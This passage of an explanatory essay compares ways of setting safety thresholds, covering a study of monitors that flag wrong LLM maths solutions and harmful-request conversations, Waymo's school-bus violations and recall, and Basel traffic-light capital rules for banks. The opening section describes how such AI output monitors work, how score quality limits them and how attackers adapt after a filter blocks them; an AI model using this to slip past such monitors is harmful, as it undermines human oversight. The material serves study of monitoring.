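Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two more elaborate monitors, which model how the scores behave at each step and run a sequential test on them, much like the always-valid score for the delivery robot. They tested the monitors on two language models solving maths problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits and caught failures at competitive rates. In the maths tests, the thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through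 a wrong solution. The elaborate monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later.

The speed comparison may be biased toward the simple thresholds. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each monitor's delay only over the failures it caught, so a monitor that also catches failures with late warning signs will look slower.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful conversations in one set using a scoring model trained for that set, but less than 80% in another set using a general safety classifier. In the maths tests, with a false alarm limit of 30%, they caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions using a dedicated scoring model, but only about half using the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions. An operator who wants fewer mistakes of both kinds should therefore improve the scores before adjusting the threshold.

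The same procedure can limit misses if the labelled conversations are harmful. To keep misses to 1 in 1,000, the operator needs at least 999 harmful examples and a threshold that catches them all. Collecting that many realistic examples is expensive, but it would produce the kind of figure that the Fable 5 announcements lack.

These guarantees hold only if future conversations come from the same source as the labelled ones. Attackers change their methods once a filter stops them, and a new model may change what people ask for. Schirmer and colleagues show that a simple fixed threshold can work well while conditions resemble the calibration data. They did not test a threshold that moves with experience, so their results don't show that a fixed one is better when conditions change. When conditions do change, the operator can label a new sample and calibrate again. This still moves the threshold,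 but the new sample includes harmful requests, which user complaints almost never include.

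## What do robotaxis and bank capital rules show?

Engineers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, change how cautiously its cars drive by updating their software. Large banks follow a written formula that raises their safety margin when they record too many violations.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo's cars used to drive so cautiously that they held up traffic. In June 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at the company, confirmed that engineers had been testing more humanlike behaviour, such as starting to roll at a crossing when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. Margines argued that assertive drivers are more predictable. Waymo said its data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist (2025), which reported the claim, had not seen those data.

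*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to pass it. One regular passenger told Bindley that the cars had become much better at getting through the city centre, but police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymo had meant to make the cars more assertive, but not to have them bend the rules.

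### The school-bus violations

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Starting in August 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to stop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year begins in Austin, and bus cameras start to record violations |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs new software on most of its fleet |
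| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix, car by car |
| 20 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations, 5 of them since 5 November |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
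| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

The recall was a formality, since every car already had the corrected software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. An earlier update had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, so a car that was stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

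No source published so far shows that the added assertiveness caused the violations. The two changes sound similar because Waymo wanted more assertive cars partly to avoid blocking traffic, and the faulty cars drove on to avoid blocking a bus. But Waymo blames the new prediction method and says the feature for making way for buses was older.

The new software may not explain every case either. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations from 19 August to 14 November, a period that began weeks before most cars had the new software. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

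#### Did the fix work?

The school district's lawyers thought Waymo's software updates hadn't fixed the problem. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) cites five violations since Waymo's assurance of 5 November that the updates were in place. In one, the car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. But Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations, so the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software.

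Later events are better evidence of a continuing problem. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November, when every car had the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry into the causes of these incidents covers 2,895 vehicles. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

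At least one later violation happened differently, after a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the same bus.

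According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

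#### Who noticed?

Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported any of the violations. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police official says staff found them only when the Atlanta incident led them to review their own camera footage. Waymo had found one case through its monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers investigated a rise in such events in October.

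NHTSA began with a single media report but concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, noting that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, it asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without that number, nobody can calculate a violation rate or compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, but they also far outnumber Waymos.

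### A good injury record with a gap in it

Waymo's overall safety record was good throughout. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo now lists about 271 million miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 instead of 58.

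These figures count crashes, so they include none of the school-bus violations. Even if 1 in 100 illegal passes led to a car hitting a child, there would be an 82% chance of no such collision in 20 passes. The injury record therefore didn't reveal a failure in this rare situation. Similarly, a long-run guarantee can hold on average while a system fails in crowds.

An automatic rule that adjusted Waymo's caution based on injuries would have had the same gap. A rule that used the bus cameras could have reacted in August, but a larger general margin might not have helped. If a car wrongly calculates that it should move out of a bus's way, keeping more distance from other vehicles wouldn't correct that calculation.

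Austin's schools asked Waymo for a more specific restriction, a suspension of driverless service for about four hours each morning and afternoon until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. The police official later complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket doesn't change how a robotaxi drives until engineers update the software, although a working fix then reaches the whole fleet within days.

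We can't tell from this case whether an automatic rule would have done better than Waymo's engineers, since nobody tried one. There is no public evidence that Waymo made its cars more assertive because of its low injury rate. Its managers said they did it for traffic flow, predictability and expansion.

### How banks count their violations

A bank's *value at risk* is a loss that its trading business should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. If the value at risk is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is an *exceedance*, a violation with a target rate of 1%. Value at risk doesn't limit the size of these losses, and a loss of $11 million counts the same as one of $500 million.

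Regulators require banks to hold *capital*, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a capital requirement for trading based on value at risk times a multiplier of at least 3. The multiplier works as a safety margin, and the committee tied it to each bank's record with what people call the *traffic-light rule*. The bank counts its exceedances over the last 250 trading days and looks up its multiplier:

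| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current column comes from the Basel standard that took effect in 2023, although several jurisdictions, including the European Union, postponed applying it. Its multipliers are lower but apply to a larger number, so they don't halve the capital required. That number is the *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, calculated for a period of market stress. Banks still count exceedances of value at risk to find their multiplier.

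The increases roughly match the error that the number of exceedances suggests. Five exceedances in 250 days is 2%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a loss exceeded on 1% of days is 2.33 standard deviations from the average, and one exceeded on 2% of days is 2.05. A bank at 2% has to raise its value at risk by a factor of 2.33/2.05, or about 1.13, to get back to 1%. Multiplying the original multiplier of 3 by 1.13 gives 3.4. Ten exceedances, or 4% of days, require a factor of 1.33, which gives 4.

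This rule handles a lack of recorded violations better than the basic rule does. The multiplier has a floor, so a bank with no exceedances gets no further reduction. Each exceedance stays in the count for 250 trading days, so a few good weeks don't cancel it. Under the current standard, if the bank can't calculate its result or its value at risk for a day, that day normally counts as an exceedance.

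The floor applies to the multiplier but not to the value at risk, which banks estimate from past prices. After a long calm period, the estimate falls and the required capital falls with it, even though the multiplier stays the same. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators therefore added a second value at risk based on a period of severe losses. The expected shortfall measure now in use serves the same purpose.

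### How often does the rule get it wrong?

A sound model can have a bad year by chance, and a poor model can have a lucky one. If exceedances are independent, the chances of ending up in each zone are:

| True share of days with an exceedance | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the target) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceedances has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, where the bank's capital multiplier doesn't rise. About one in nine sound models ends up in the yellow zone.

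Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone started at four exceedances, the 2% model would stay green only 26% of the time, but 24% of sound models would leave the green zone. Both error rates are high because 250 days provide little evidence about a 1% risk. Even after a year with no exceedances, the 3/n calculation puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.2%, still above 1%.

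More data would help distinguish sound models from unsound ones. With 1,000 days of data and a green zone of up to 14 exceedances, about 8% of sound models would fall outside the zone, and about 10% of models with a 2% exceedance rate would stay inside it. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank will have changed both its investments and its model.

### March 2020

Share and bond prices swung sharply in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and many banks recorded several exceedances within weeks. This could happen even to a bank with an ordinary model. If daily price swings triple before the model adjusts, a loss that was 2.33 standard deviations from the average is now only 0.78 away. The bank's losses then exceed its value at risk on about 22% of days, so five exceedances take about a month.

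The traffic-light rule would have raised capital requirements when value at risk was rising anyway. Suppose a bank's value at risk doubles from $10 million to $20 million while its multiplier goes from 3 to 4. Its requirement rises from $30 million to $80 million, and $20 million of that increase comes from the higher multiplier.

Supervisors softened this automatic tightening. In March, the Bank of England let banks offset the higher multiplier by reducing another capital requirement for trading risks. In April, the European Central Bank lowered a part of the multiplier that it sets itself. A European Union law passed in June allowed supervisors to leave exceedances from 2020 and 2021 out of the count if they didn't result from flaws in the bank's model.

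The main argument for this relief is that the exceedances had a common cause. The rule counts each one as separate evidence against a bank's model, but ten exceedances during one market crash are much weaker evidence than ten spread over a year. Tightening could also have done harm, because banks that need more capital quickly may sell assets or stop trading, and if many do so together, prices swing even more. By contrast, a delivery robot that keeps a larger distance doesn't make the pavement more dangerous for everyone else.

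The argument against relief is that the losses were real whatever caused them, and that capital exists for such periods. A model that fails whenever markets change suddenly arguably has a flaw, so the condition in the European law is hard to apply. Banks that expect relief in the next crisis also have less reason to prepare their models for it. If supervisors relax the rule in bad times without tightening it in good times, average capital ends up lower than intended.

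Both arguments have force, but the argument for relief is stronger for the multiplier than for capital requirements in general. Value at risk had already risen in response to the new conditions, and the multiplier is meant to correct bad models. The events of 2020 can't show whether the relief prevented any harm, because central banks were buying huge amounts of bonds at the same time and there was no comparable group of banks under the unmodified rule.

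The bank case shows that supervisors may override an automatic rule when violations cluster. Excluding exceedances also changes what the record means. Suppose a bank had eight exceedances in March 2020 and no others that year. If its supervisor excluded all eight, its official count was zero, the same as for a bank that had no exceedances even during the crash.
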